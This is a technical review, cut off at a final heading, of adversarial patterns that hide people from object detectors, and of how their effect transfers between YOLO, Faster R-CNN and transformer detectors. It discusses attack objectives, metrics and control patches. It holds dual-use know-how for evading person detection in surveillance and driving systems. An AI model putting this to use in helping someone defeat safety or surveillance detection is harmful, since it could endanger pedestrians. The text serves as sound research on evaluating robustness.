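# How well person-hiding adversarial patterns transfer between detectors

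## Detectors, person-hiding patterns and how transfer is measured

A person-hiding adversarial pattern is an image, printed on a patch or a garment, that keeps an object detector from reporting the person who carries or wears it. An object detector is a computer vision model that draws boxes around the objects in a picture and gives each box a class label, such as "person", and a confidence score. Surveillance systems, cars and robots use detectors to count, follow or steer around people. The pattern exploits how a trained model computes its scores, and a human observer can still see the person clearly.

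This line of research goes back to Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019). In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, they used a printed board held in front of the body to hide people from YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time. They made the pattern with full access to YOLOv2 and tested it on the same detector. Someone who wants to get past a real camera seldom knows which detector processes the footage, and the operator can retrain or replace the model at any time. Much of the practical risk therefore depends on transfer, the effect a pattern has on detectors other than the one used to optimize it.

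Transfer is hard to measure because even a blank sheet of paper in front of the chest makes a detector miss some people, and because researchers have used several inconsistent criteria for counting a person as "hidden".

### How detectors produce boxes

Most detectors first pass the image through a backbone, a neural network that condenses it into a coarse grid of features. They differ in how they predict boxes from that grid.

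Two-stage detectors, of which Faster R-CNN is the standard example, use two networks in sequence. The first, a region proposal network, places k candidate boxes (called priors or anchors) of various sizes and proportions at each position of a grid. A grid W′ wide and H′ high therefore has W′ × H′ × k boxes, as Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, the first systematic study of transfer between person detectors. For each box, the first network computes a correction to its position and size, and an objectness score, which rates how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. Only the high-scoring boxes go to the second network, which classifies their contents.

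One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, SSD and RetinaNet, predict boxes and classes in a single pass. In YOLOv2, for example, the output grid is 32 times coarser than the input image and each cell holds five candidate boxes, so an image of 416 by 416 pixels gives a grid of 13 by 13 cells and 845 candidates. Each candidate has a position, a width and height, an objectness probability and one probability per class. Later one-stage models, such as FCOS and YOLOv8, do not use hand-designed anchors and predict a box directly from each grid position. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that the YOLO family remains the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. They work for Ultralytics, which developed several YOLO versions.

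A person in the picture covers many grid positions, so a detector produces many candidate boxes for the same person. It removes the duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS first discards every candidate whose confidence, usually the product of objectness and class score, is below a threshold. It then keeps the most confident remaining box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next most confident box left. NMS measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

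This clean-up step makes it hard to hide a person. If a pattern lowers only the best candidate's score, NMS keeps a neighbouring candidate instead, and the person still gets a box. Wu and colleagues point out that hundreds or thousands of candidates may overlap one object, and that an attack has to push all of them below the threshold at once. An attack on an image classifier only has to change one set of class scores for the whole picture.

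Transformer detectors take another route. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, introduced the first prominent one, DETR. It has a fixed number N of learned vectors, the object queries, with N well above the number of objects in a typical image. Through attention, a mechanism that lets each query draw on every part of the image and on the other queries, each of them ends up as either a box with a class or the verdict "no object". During training an algorithm pairs true objects with predictions one to one, picking the assignment σ with the lowest total cost:

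$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(y_i, \hat{y}_{\sigma(i)})$$

Here y is the list of true objects, padded to length N with "no object" entries, and ŷ is the list of predictions. The matching cost combines the predicted probability of the correct class with how well the predicted box fits the true one. Since only one query is matched to each object, duplicates are rare, and DETR needs neither anchors nor NMS.

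Two later YOLO models, YOLOv10 and YOLO26, can also run without NMS. They train two output branches together, one that assigns many predictions to each object and one that assigns a single prediction, and can use the single-prediction branch at run time. Jocher and colleagues note that most detectors built on convolutional networks still depend on NMS. Removing NMS does not reduce the attacker's task to suppressing one box, because the detector still has spare queries or grid positions, and in principle another of them can detect the person when the usual one fails.

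### The objective behind a pattern

Before 2019, physical attacks on detectors had mostly targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in build, clothing and pose and appear against different backgrounds, so Thys and colleagues optimized one pattern over a collection of pedestrian photographs. The detector first finds the people in a batch of images. Software then pastes the current pattern onto each person, and the detector runs again. The scores it still gives to people are combined into a loss, a single number that the optimization tries to reduce. The gradient of that loss, computed back through the network, shows how each pixel of the pattern should change. The detector's own weights stay fixed.

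Thys and colleagues tested three scores for the loss to minimize and measured the share of people YOLOv2 still detected at one fixed confidence threshold. YOLOv2 detected 77.58% of people when the loss used the class score for "person", 39.31% with the product of class score and objectness, and 26.46% with objectness alone. With a patch of random noise, it detected 87.14%. Minimizing the class score worked poorly partly because lowering the "person" score tended to raise the score for another class. One of their patterns came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. They expected such a pattern to transfer poorly to detectors whose training data contained no teddy bears.

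Wu and colleagues put the objectness approach into a form that addresses every candidate box:

$$L_{\text{obj}}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_{i} \max\{S_i(R_\theta(I, P)) + 1,\ 0\}^2$$

P is the pattern and I is a training image. The function R pastes the pattern onto each person in the image after a random transformation θ, which changes properties such as brightness, rotation and position. S_i is the score of candidate box i, scaled so that a positive value means a detection. A box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the sum, and a box with a score of 0 adds 1. Boxes at −1 or below add nothing, so the optimization does not lower their scores further, since the detector already rejects them. Because the sum covers all candidate boxes, a pattern cannot reach a low loss by suppressing one box while a neighbouring box still scores high.

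The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over images and transformations, and it has two effects. Averaging over images makes the pattern universal, which in this literature means that it should work on any person in any scene. Averaging over transformations makes it tolerate changes of light and viewing angle. The full problem adds a smoothness term:

$$\min_{P}\ L_{\text{obj}}(P) + \gamma \cdot TV(P)$$

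The total variation term, TV, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels to discourage isolated specks of colour, and the weight γ keeps its influence small. Thys and colleagues used a similar term and another that favours colours a printer can reproduce.

The objective averages one detector's scores over people, scenes and lighting, so a pattern that is universal in this sense need not transfer to other detectors at all. If it does, the reason must be something the two detectors share. Attackers can also include scores from several detectors in the objective, but they then have to obtain and run them all.

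### Surrogates, victims and what the attacker knows

Computing the gradient requires access to the detector's weights. The detector used to compute it is the surrogate, and the detector on which researchers then test the pattern is the victim. In a white-box test the two are the same, while in a black-box test the attacker does not know the victim's internals.

*T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to attack a black-box detector. A query-based attack sends images to the victim detector and adjusts the pattern according to its output. This requires access to that output, and a long run of odd queries may give the attacker away. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker optimizes the pattern on a surrogate detector, without querying the victim, and hopes that it also works on the victim. Of the two, only the transfer-based attack is possible for someone who walks past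 a camera without access to the system behind it.

Wu and colleagues call an attack "black-box" whenever the surrogate and victim have different parameters, whether the victim is the same architecture retrained from scratch or a model from another family. Thys and colleagues commented only on transfer to "completely different architectures like Faster R-CNN". In a closing paragraph on future work, they wrote that their patterns did not transfer well to such architectures, but gave no figures. They suggested optimizing against several architectures at the same time.

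### Average precision and attack success rate

Two kinds of score dominate the literature. Both begin by matching the detector's boxes with the true ones. A predicted box that overlaps a true box with an IoU of at least 0.5, the customary threshold, counts as a true positive (TP). A box without such a partner is a false positive (FP), and a person without a matching box is a false negative (FN). From these follow precision, the share of boxes that are right, and recall, the share of people found:

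$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

A stricter confidence threshold gives higher precision but lower recall. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, so it equals AP when people are the only class tested. A lower value under attack means a stronger attack. Some studies, including *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), also average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This gives lower values than AP at 0.5 alone, because predicted boxes must match the true ones more closely.

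The attack success rate (ASR) is easier to read. It is the share of people whom the detector fails to find at fixed thresholds:

$$ASR = 1 - \frac{TP}{\text{number of people}}$$

Its weakness is that researchers must choose those thresholds. Thys and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.4 for YOLOv2. Wu and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for most of their detectors, and more recent studies often use 0.5. A pattern that lowers the detector's confidence in a person from 0.9 to 0.45 succeeds at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.4. AP avoids this choice, so Wu and colleagues reported both measures.

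Studies also differ in what they count as the true box. Many attack studies run the detector on the clean images and use its predictions, rather than human annotations, as the ground truth, so its clean mAP is 100 by construction. Thys and colleagues did this, as did the T-SEA team. This lets researchers test on any video without labelling it by hand, and people the detector would have missed anyway do not count as successes for the attack.

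Using a detector's own detections on clean images as the reference also has drawbacks. The test leaves out people the detector misses in those images and counts its false alarms as people. Because each detector has its own reference, the tests for two victim detectors in the same table differ slightly. The scores also aren't comparable with those from annotated data. Wu and colleagues used the human labels of COCO, a large public image collection, on which their detectors scored between 62.7 and 82.2 AP without any patch. A score of 40 under attack is therefore a loss of 60 points from the clean score of 100 when the detector supplies the reference, but a loss of perhaps 25 to 40 points with human labels.

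### When a missing box is not a hidden person

An attack can succeed by both AP and ASR while the detector still marks the person. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. A pattern may break one box into several smaller ones, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the true box. The person then counts as missed, and the fragments count as false positives, which lowers AP further. Or the detector may return a single box that is too small, such as one around the head and shoulders. Cao and colleagues, who study driving, observe that a car would still brake for such a box. An alarm that reacts to any "person" box would also go off.

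They propose a stricter criterion that counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps the true one at all. Their practical attack success rate (PASR) is the share of images in which at least one person is hidden by this criterion. In their experiments with a T-SEA pattern made and tested on YOLOv2, PASR was lower than ASR, at 67.18% against 73.26%. For YOLOv5 it was higher, at 40.77% against 35.88%. This can happen because an image of a group counts as a success even if only one person is hidden. PASR is therefore not always the more cautious estimate, and neither rate can be converted into the other.

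Wu and colleagues had already counted a photograph as a full success when the detector drew no box on the person, and as a partial success when a box covered less than half of the person. They found that AP made the damage from printed clothing look larger than success rates did, because the detector tended to draw several fragmented boxes on the people it did find.

Fragmentation probably accounts for little of the reported effect when recent detectors are attacked white-box. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, sorted failures by the detector's output. On YOLO11s, the attack succeeded on 78.3% of the counted test images, and on 72.8% the detector produced no person box at all. The corresponding figures were 65.3% and 62.2% for YOLO26s, and 61.9% and 53.5% for RT-DETRv2, a transformer detector. In the remaining successes, the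 detector put boxes in the wrong place. The study pasted the patterns into images digitally and did not examine transfer. The share of true disappearances may well be smaller when a weak pattern is used on a detector it was not trained against, because scores drop less.

### What a blank patch already does

A patch on the chest covers part of the person, which hurts detection whatever the patch shows. To separate this occlusion from the adversarial effect, researchers also test control patches of the same size in the same place, usually plain grey, plain white or random noise.

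The control patches alone lower detection scores substantially. In the T-SEA tables, where every detector starts from 100 mAP, Faster R-CNN drops to 61.75 with a grey patch, 60.35 with a white one and 63.41 with random noise, while YOLOv5 drops only to 81.86 with the same grey patch. An attacked score of 60 would therefore be about 20 points below what any blank patch achieves on YOLOv5, but would show no transfer on Faster R-CNN. One pattern in the same comparison, designed to look natural and optimized on YOLOv2, brings Faster R-CNN down to 56.6, which is 43 points below the starting score but less than 4 below the white patch.

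Wu and colleagues found a similar imbalance on annotated images. Their grey patch lowered the AP of a Faster R-CNN model by 32 points, from 82.2 to 50.0, but lowered YOLOv3's by only 16, from 81.6 to 65.6. The colour of a plain patch hardly mattered. They searched for the uniform colour that hurt YOLOv2 most, and in the final test it did no better than grey.

They added two subtler controls. The first was a crop from a Georges Seurat painting that looked much like their best pattern, with similar colours and small figures, but it did not consistently beat grey. The second was the pattern itself, held upside down in front of the camera, which changes the arrangement but keeps the colours, contrast and texture. It performed poorly, which suggested to them that optimized patterns exploit specific learned behaviour of the detector and not a general weakness to busy prints.

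A control also shows when a threshold is badly chosen. In *AdvSerial*, a study of roadside cameras, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested blank and optimized patterns on YOLOv2 at several IoU thresholds. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for the three controls and for the pattern of Thys and colleagues.

| IoU threshold | White | Grey | Random noise | Thys and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
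| 0.3 | 14.29 | 12.76 | 14.29 | 52.38 |
| 0.5 | 16.95 | 13.33 | 14.29 | 52.57 |
| 0.7 | 42.29 | 31.43 | 28.00 | 58.10 |
| 0.9 | 98.86 | 97.52 | 96.76 | 96.76 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the optimized pattern is about three times as effective as a white patch. At 0.9, the white patch beats the optimized pattern, with a measured success rate of 98.86%. A threshold of 0.9 requires the predicted box to match the true one almost exactly. Any disturbance shifts the edges by more than that allows, so an attack can count as a success even though the person is still detected. The running text of *AdvSerial* puts all the controls below 15% at thresholds up to 0.5, which the white patch's 16.95% contradicts. Liang and colleagues saw the same inflation in a vision-language model, which writes box coordinates as text in answer to a prompt. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lifted the measured success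 rate from 20.1% to 95.6%, although the model returned a box every time.

Control results from one study cannot be assumed to hold in another. In *AdvSerial*, a white patch defeats Faster R-CNN in only 5.52% of cases at an IoU of 0.5, fewer than for YOLOv2, whereas in the T-SEA tables blank patches hurt Faster R-CNN more than YOLOv2. Part of the difference may come from the scores, since AP penalizes surplus boxes and a success rate does not. The images and patch placement also differ. Studies also need a baseline for images without any pattern. In simulated scenes of this kind, *AdvSerial* reports "success" rates from 5.56% on a sunny day to 30.56% on a clear night, because the detector missed people in the dark.

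Subtracting the control from the result seems the obvious correction, but it can err in the other direction. Suppose a grey patch defeats the detector on 30 images out of 100, and the optimized pattern defeats it on the same 30 and 35 more. The raw rate is 65% and the difference 35 points. Yet only 70 images were still open to the pattern, and it broke half of them. Liang and colleagues report this last figure, which they call the conditional attack success rate:

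$$cASR = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} f_i$$

G is the set of images on which the detector still finds the person behind a grey patch, and f_i is 1 if the optimized pattern then defeats it and 0 otherwise. They argue that raw rates especially penalize precise detectors, because a tight box loses overlap as soon as something covers the middle of the body, while a loose box keeps enough to count as a detection. This measure is the most suitable existing one for studying transfer, because it isolates what the optimization adds on each victim detector. Most published transfer tables predate it, but where they include a row for a grey or white patch, a reader can at least subtract that patch's effect from the optimized pattern's.

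### A common test in simulation

Papers use different images, thresholds and reference boxes, so comparing their figures is risky. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to make results comparable. They applied published patterns to virtual pedestrians and vehicles in CARLA, a driving simulator that, unlike an outdoor experiment, can repeat a scene exactly with only the pattern changed. They used 7,200 images per attack, covering ten weather conditions, eight directions around the target, two camera elevations and five distances. Clean and random-noise versions of the same scenes served as baselines. The benchmark covers 23 attacks, 13 of which appear in the person tests, and 48 detectors from the one-stage, two-stage and transformer families.

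Its main score is recall, on the argument that a hiding attack aims at missed people and that false positives only blur the picture. Its "ASR" is accordingly a relative loss:

$$ASR = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

where M is the chosen detection score. If recall falls from 90% to 72%, the ASR is 20%. This is a third meaning of the same abbreviation, and because it compares with clean scenes and not with the noise baseline, it includes whatever an arbitrary print would have done. Readers of the benchmark should also know that it describes the 0.5 in "mAP50" as a confidence threshold, where the field normally means an IoU threshold.

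Most person-hiding attacks stayed below 20% on this measure. Attacks on vehicles did better, with some above 70%, which Lian and colleagues attribute to their having been optimized over three-dimensional scenes. The flat patches used to hide people lost most of the strength reported in their original papers. Lian and colleagues attribute this loss to detectors that were newer and more robust than the ones originally attacked, and to harder scenes in which the camera circled the target. Only the change of detectors concerns transfer, and the overall scores do not separate its effect from that of the camera angles.

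## Measured transfer between architectures and YOLO versions

Researchers build a transfer matrix to separate the effect of changing the detector from the effect of changing the scene. They make a pattern using each of several detectors, then test every pattern on every detector with the same images and patch placement. The diagonal of the matrix holds the white-box results, and the other entries measure transfer. A strong off-diagonal result can mean that the two detectors share a weakness, that the pattern works on detectors in general, or that the tested detector fails under any patch. Control patches and comparisons across a whole row or column help to tell these cases apart.

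### YOLO and Faster R-CNN

Wu and colleagues published an early matrix of this kind for person detectors, covering two YOLO models and two versions of Faster R-CNN, all pretrained on COCO. Both Faster R-CNN models have a ResNet-50 backbone, but R50-C4 proposes regions from features at a single resolution, while R50-FPN uses a pyramid of several resolutions. The table gives the AP for people. The figures in brackets show how many points further the pattern lowers AP than a grey patch does on the same victim detector.

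| Pattern | on R50-C4 | on R50-FPN | on YOLOv2 | on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Grey patch | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Made on R50-C4 | 24.5 (21.4) | 31.4 (18.6) | 37.9 (10.1) | 57.6 (8.0) |
| Made on R50-FPN | 20.9 (25.0) | 23.5 (26.5) | 22.6 (25.4) | 40.2 (25.4) |
| Made on YOLOv2 | 21.1 (24.8) | 21.5 (28.5) | 10.7 (37.3) | 18.1 (47.5) |
| Made on YOLOv3 | 28.3 (17.6) | 31.5 (18.5) | 20.0 (28.0) | 17.8 (47.8) |

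The YOLOv2 pattern lowers R50-FPN from 82.2 to 21.5. A grey patch alone causes about 32 points of that drop, and the other 28.5 are due to transfer. In the opposite direction, the R50-C4 pattern leaves YOLOv3 at 57.6, only 8 points lower than a grey patch does. Wu and colleagues concluded that YOLO patterns transfer effectively to Faster R-CNN, while Faster R-CNN patterns are not very effective against YOLO.

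The grey row supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The R50-FPN pattern lowers AP on each of the four detectors by about 25 points more than the grey patch does. This extra drop is 53% of the AP left by the grey patch on YOLOv2, the same share as on the pattern's own detector, and 39% on YOLOv3. The pattern is less effective against the YOLO models than their own patterns, but it loses little of its effect when the architecture changes. The asymmetry comes largely from the R50-C4 pattern.

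On both Faster R-CNN models in the table, the YOLOv2 pattern does better than the white-box pattern, which was made on the model being attacked. A transferred pattern can therefore beat a white-box one, because some surrogates produce stronger patterns than others.

Wu and colleagues also tested their patterns on retrained copies of these detectors, where the patterns stayed strong, and on six other models, including Mask R-CNN, RetinaNet and FCOS. Every pattern considerably lowered the AP for people. But all six models build on ResNet or its close relative ResNeXt, so they are a fairly mild test of patterns made using ResNet-based surrogates.

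In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later reported evidence for the opposite. They designed a pattern whose parts work independently, so that it remains effective when a hand covers some of it. They made one version against each of YOLOv2, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested each version on six detectors. For comparison, they included AdvTexture, an earlier repeating print that can cover a whole garment. They used each detector's own detections on clean images as the reference, so the AP without a patch is about 100.

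| Pattern | on YOLOv2 | on YOLOv3 | on YOLOv5 | on Faster R-CNN | on Mask R-CNN | on RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture, made on YOLOv2 | 36.52 | 87.98 | 90.72 | 75.50 | 70.85 | 71.09 |
| DePatch, made on YOLOv2 | 20.06 | 32.09 | 60.41 | 55.00 | 53.70 | 66.13 |
| DePatch, made on YOLOv5 | 38.56 | 56.16 | 40.32 | 53.68 | 51.45 | 64.72 |
| DePatch, made on Faster R-CNN | 34.99 | 25.67 | 39.37 | 22.88 | 25.93 | 29.01 |

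Cheng and colleagues describe transfer as outstanding within the YOLO series and within the R-CNN series, and suggest that transfer between the two may need a better objective or several surrogates. Their figures only partly fit this description. The Faster R-CNN pattern lowers YOLOv3 to 25.67, further than either YOLO pattern does, and works slightly better on YOLOv5 than the pattern made on YOLOv5. The YOLOv5 pattern degrades Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN slightly more than it degrades YOLOv3, which is in its own series.

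Cheng and colleagues tested a control patch of random noise on YOLOv2, where it left the AP at 96.09, but not on the other five detectors. The AdvTexture row can serve as a rough substitute for the missing controls, because they scaled all patterns to the same area. AdvTexture is an optimized pattern and leaves Faster R-CNN at 75.50, so occlusion alone probably lowers that detector's AP by no more than about 25 points. At least 20 points of the drop to 55.00 that DePatch achieves from YOLOv2 would then be real transfer.

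Cheng and colleagues also made a repeating version of DePatch for clothing. When made on Faster R-CNN, it transfers worse to YOLOv3 than the plain version does, leaving the detector at 50.53 instead of 25.67. When made on YOLOv2, it transfers better to RetinaNet, which falls to 45.19 instead of 66.13. Only the pattern's design differs in each comparison, so a transfer matrix describes the attack method as much as the detectors, and neither direction between YOLO and Faster R-CNN is reliably easier.

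Both of these matrices use AP. In *AdvSerial*, Huang and colleagues instead measured success rates. They tested seven published patterns, all made on YOLOv2, against both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, with white, grey and random patches as controls. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the published patterns defeated Faster R-CNN in 20.38% to 30.29% of cases, and the controls did so in 5.52% to 6.29%. The pattern of Thys and colleagues succeeded in 52.57% of cases on YOLOv2 and 25.71% on Faster R-CNN. If it works on every image where a grey patch does, then it defeated YOLOv2 on 45% of the remaining images and Faster R-CNN on 21%, so roughly half of the effect transferred. Transfer to Faster R-CNN is therefore weak, as Thys and colleagues had reported, but well above zero.

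The transfer of Huang and colleagues' own pattern is harder to assess. In the same comparison, it reaches 79.24% on Faster R-CNN, and according to the caption, YOLOv2 was the surrogate for every pattern in the table. Yet in their transfer matrix, which covers YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, the results for patterns transferred from YOLO to Faster R-CNN range from 3.81% to 29.90%. They attribute this sharp decline to architectural mismatch and do not mention the 79.24%.

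Different test images are unlikely to explain the gap, because nearly all the percentages from both experiments are whole multiples of 1/525, which suggests tests of the same size. A mislabelled surrogate would explain it. Huang and colleagues also made a version of their pattern on Faster R-CNN, and 79% would be an ordinary white-box result for that version. The mislabelling is a guess, but the range in the matrix is the safer figure to use because it agrees with the results of the seven other YOLOv2 patterns. The lower end of that range, 3.81%, is below the success rate of a blank patch and so means no transfer.

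### Newer YOLO versions

An operator who replaces a detector often moves to a newer YOLO model, so transfer within this family matters as much as transfer between families. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of this in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*. They used 28 real-time detectors, which were several sizes of YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, together with YOLO-NAS, a separate branch of the family, and RT-DETR, a real-time transformer detector. They made ten patterns on each detector, which keeps one unlucky optimization run from deciding a result, and tried all 280 patterns on all 28 detectors.

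The study measures transfer as the relative drop in mAP. It presents the results as colour-coded grids without a table of values, so readers can rank the drops but can't tell their exact sizes. Patterns made on larger models usually transferred better than patterns made on smaller models of the same version. Patterns from the large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best, and those from YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred least. Sufficiently large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were also the most resistant to patterns from other versions.

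Among these versions, patterns transferred more easily from newer detectors to older ones than the reverse. The *AdvSerial* matrix contains a similar case across a wider version gap. A pattern made on YOLOv5 defeated YOLOv2 in 87.05% of cases, the best transfer result that Huang and colleagues single out. Part of the reason is surely that patterns from almost any source defeat YOLOv2 easily.

Patterns made on YOLO-NAS transferred poorly to other detectors and were also weak against YOLO-NAS itself. Bayer and colleagues found that patterns made on almost every other group of detectors degraded detection by YOLO-NAS more than its own patterns did. The exceptions were patterns from RT-DETR and the small YOLOv8 models. The poor transfer may therefore reflect an optimization that never found a strong pattern, and it is not evidence that YOLO-NAS has weaknesses that other detectors lack.

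Bayer and colleagues made all their patterns on INRIA Person, a small set of pedestrian photographs, and repeated the tests on images from COCO. The ranking of surrogates stayed much the same, although the YOLOv7 models were much more sensitive on COCO. Random noise, used as a control, barely affected mAP on INRIA Person but lowered it much more on COCO, so equal drops on the two sets do not mean equal transfer.

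Plain grey was also an awkward control because all the detectors reacted to one shade, exactly halfway between black and white. Bayer and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of training. Developers commonly fill the margins of training images with this grey, so a detector may have learned to treat it as empty space. They did not test the idea. If they are right, a mid-grey patch does more than cover part of the body, and subtracting its effect understates transfer. Wu and colleagues had found that the colour of a plain patch hardly mattered, but they tested older detectors.

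The most useful figures for current YOLO versions come from *AdvSerial* (July 2026). Huang and colleagues tested eight patterns made on YOLOv2 against the "nano" models, the smallest size, of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12. The patterns include those of Thys and colleagues, T-SEA and AdvTexture; AdvTshirt, an early shirt print; NatPatch, which is meant to look natural; and two recent designs, TRDPatch and AdvReal. The table gives recall, the percentage of people the detector still found.

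| Pattern, made on YOLOv2 | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 92.00 | 96.65 | 95.43 |
| AdvTshirt | 95.62 | 92.83 | 97.14 |
| NatPatch | 98.29 | 96.97 | 98.29 |
| AdvTexture | 96.95 | 94.64 | 97.14 |
| T-SEA | 95.43 | 97.62 | 94.67 |
| TRDPatch | 94.48 | 97.73 | 95.43 |
| AdvReal | 82.86 | 85.88 | 92.57 |
| AdvSerial | 63.81 | 67.05 | 92.38 |

The table has no row for clean images or for a blank patch, so the exact effect of each pattern is unknown. However, recall cannot exceed 100%, so the first six patterns lower the newer detectors' recall by at most 8 points, and that includes people the detectors would have missed anyway. Clean recall is also unlikely to be much below 98%, since recall stays that high with some patterns. The same six patterns succeeded in 40% to 69% of cases on YOLOv2, so they have lost nearly all of their effect against these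 three newer models.

The AdvSerial pattern is an exception on two of the models. YOLOv8n missed 36% of people and YOLOv10n 33%, far above any plausible clean baseline. Both figures are still much lower than the method's 89.71% success rate on YOLOv2. The pattern's lead over AdvReal, the next best, is 19.05 points on YOLOv8n and 18.83 on YOLOv10n, so the table does not support Huang and colleagues' claim that its advantage grows on YOLOv10n, which works without NMS.

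The advantage disappears on YOLOv12n, where recall stays at 92.38%, practically the same as with AdvReal and only about 2 points lower than with T-SEA. Unlike its predecessors, YOLOv12 relies on attention inside the backbone, which may contribute to this result. A single nano model is weak evidence for that explanation, and for any claim that each new version is safer than the last.

The choice of nano models also limits the comparison. Bayer and colleagues found that the resistance of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 depended on model size, so a larger YOLOv10 might well have lost less recall than YOLOv10n. None of the matrices in this section includes YOLO26, the current Ultralytics model.

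The simulated benchmark of Lian and colleagues is broader but less detailed. Each of its 13 person patterns was made using one or at most a few detectors, so nearly all of its 624 pattern-detector pairings test transfer. Lian and colleagues list the YOLO models (here YOLOv5 to YOLOv8 and YOLOX), EfficientNet and RTMDet among the most robust one-stage detectors. They also report that the most accurate detectors were not necessarily the most robust.

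AdvTexture was the most effective person pattern in the benchmark, but it had almost no effect on YOLOv3 or YOLOv5 in tests by Cheng and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the set-ups. In the benchmark's simulation, the camera circles the target, which favours a design made for whole garments over a flat patch on the chest. Cheng and colleagues shrank every pattern to the same area, which removes that advantage. The benchmark ranking therefore reflects visibility from all sides more than transfer between detectors.

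### A conflicting report of strong transfer

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, report far stronger transfer than any of the studies above. Their method, TriPatch, uses a single objective to lower the confidence scores, push the predicted boxes away from the person, and disturb NMS. They tested it on eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN, with images from INRIA Person and COCO. The mAP was 45 or lower for every pairing of surrogate and victim, on a scale where the clean score is set to 100.

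The table header and the running text disagree about which detector is the surrogate and which is the victim. The header puts the victims in the rows and the detectors used for training in the columns, while the text reverses them. On INRIA Person images, the two entries that pair YOLOv2 with Faster R-CNN are 1.15 and 44.25. If the header is right, a pattern trained on YOLOv2 hides people from Faster R-CNN almost completely. If the text is right, that pattern leaves Faster R-CNN at 44.25, and 1.15 is the result for YOLOv2 against a pattern trained on Faster R-CNN.

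The reading in the text is the plausible one. If the header were right, the YOLOv2 pattern would push all eight detectors to 1.15 or lower on INRIA Person. On Faster R-CNN, it would beat the pattern made on that detector, which reaches only 28.40, by 27 points. If the text is right, any pattern can fool YOLOv2, as in other studies. Yan and colleagues' comparison with five earlier attacks also supports the text, since YOLOv2 was the easiest detector to fool for four of the five and Faster R-CNN was the hardest for four of the five. The table below follows the text and shows part of the INRIA Person results.

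| TriPatch made on | on YOLOv2 | on YOLOv3 | on YOLOv4 | on YOLOv5 | on YOLOv8 | on YOLOv9 | on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.89 | 14.71 | 37.16 | 4.99 | 12.35 | 15.67 | 44.25 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.29 | 13.44 | 31.92 | 6.19 | 19.85 | 23.47 | 32.21 |
| YOLOv9 | 0.31 | 13.29 | 31.64 | 7.76 | 12.41 | 6.95 | 32.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.15 | 11.49 | 36.86 | 10.21 | 20.67 | 14.83 | 28.40 |

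In the table, the victim matters much more than the surrogate. YOLOv2 collapses under every pattern, while YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN hold up best against each of the four. For most victims, changing the surrogate moves the score by less than the difference between an easy and a hard victim. The study has no controls, which are indispensable here because a blank patch could produce the same ordering. In the T-SEA tables, which also start from 100, a grey patch alone lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 61.75. That value cannot be applied directly to this study, since Yan and colleagues found that the strength of their attack depends on patch size, but it does suggest that a good part of the drop on Faster R-CNN has nothing to do with optimization.

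The conflict with *AdvSerial* remains large on either reading. A YOLOv2 pattern leaves YOLOv8 with an mAP of 12.35 here, but in *AdvSerial* most YOLOv2 patterns left YOLOv8n with a recall above 92%, and the strongest left 63.81%. Some of the gap arises because AP penalizes surplus boxes and recall does not. The difference in images probably explains more. Yan and colleagues pasted a patch onto people in photographs, whereas Huang and colleagues rendered figures in printed clothing from many directions, against footage from roadside cameras. The attack methods also differ.

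Yan and colleagues also wrongly state that their TriPatch attacks were generally more effective on INRIA Person than on COCO. In 55 of the 64 pairings, the mAP is lower on COCO. Their comparison with earlier methods does not help establish transfer either, because its TriPatch figures are the white-box results from the diagonal. The study has no controls and a mislabelled axis, so it is weak evidence for the claim that patterns now transfer freely across detectors.

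### Transformer detectors

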